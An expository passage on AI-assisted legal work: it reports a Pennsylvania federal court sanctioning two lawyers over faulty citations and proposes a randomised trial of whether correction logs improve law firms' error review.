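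Small offices could share the work by pooling their public summaries. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania tried a different way to spread lessons after it identified eight places in a motion where two lawyers had cited unsuitable authorities or misquoted them. It let their side confirm the sources of the errors before it decided on sanctions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026), one lawyer must pay $4,000 to a non-profit legal service, and the other must share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers. An account of how each error arose would probably teach that group more than a policy would.

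It is still unclear whether correction logs reduce errors in legal work. The trials in Los Angeles and Minnesota compared people working with and without AI, and neither tested a log. The court decisions show why a record of checks and errors would be useful, but they cannot show how many errors it would prevent.

A large firm could test whether keeping and discussing correction logs improves review by randomly assigning some teams to keep logs and discuss them monthly, while others work as before. After six months, it could test both groups on the same planted errors. Comparing the number of errors each group reports would be misleading, because teams that keep logs will probably report more errors even if they make fewer.
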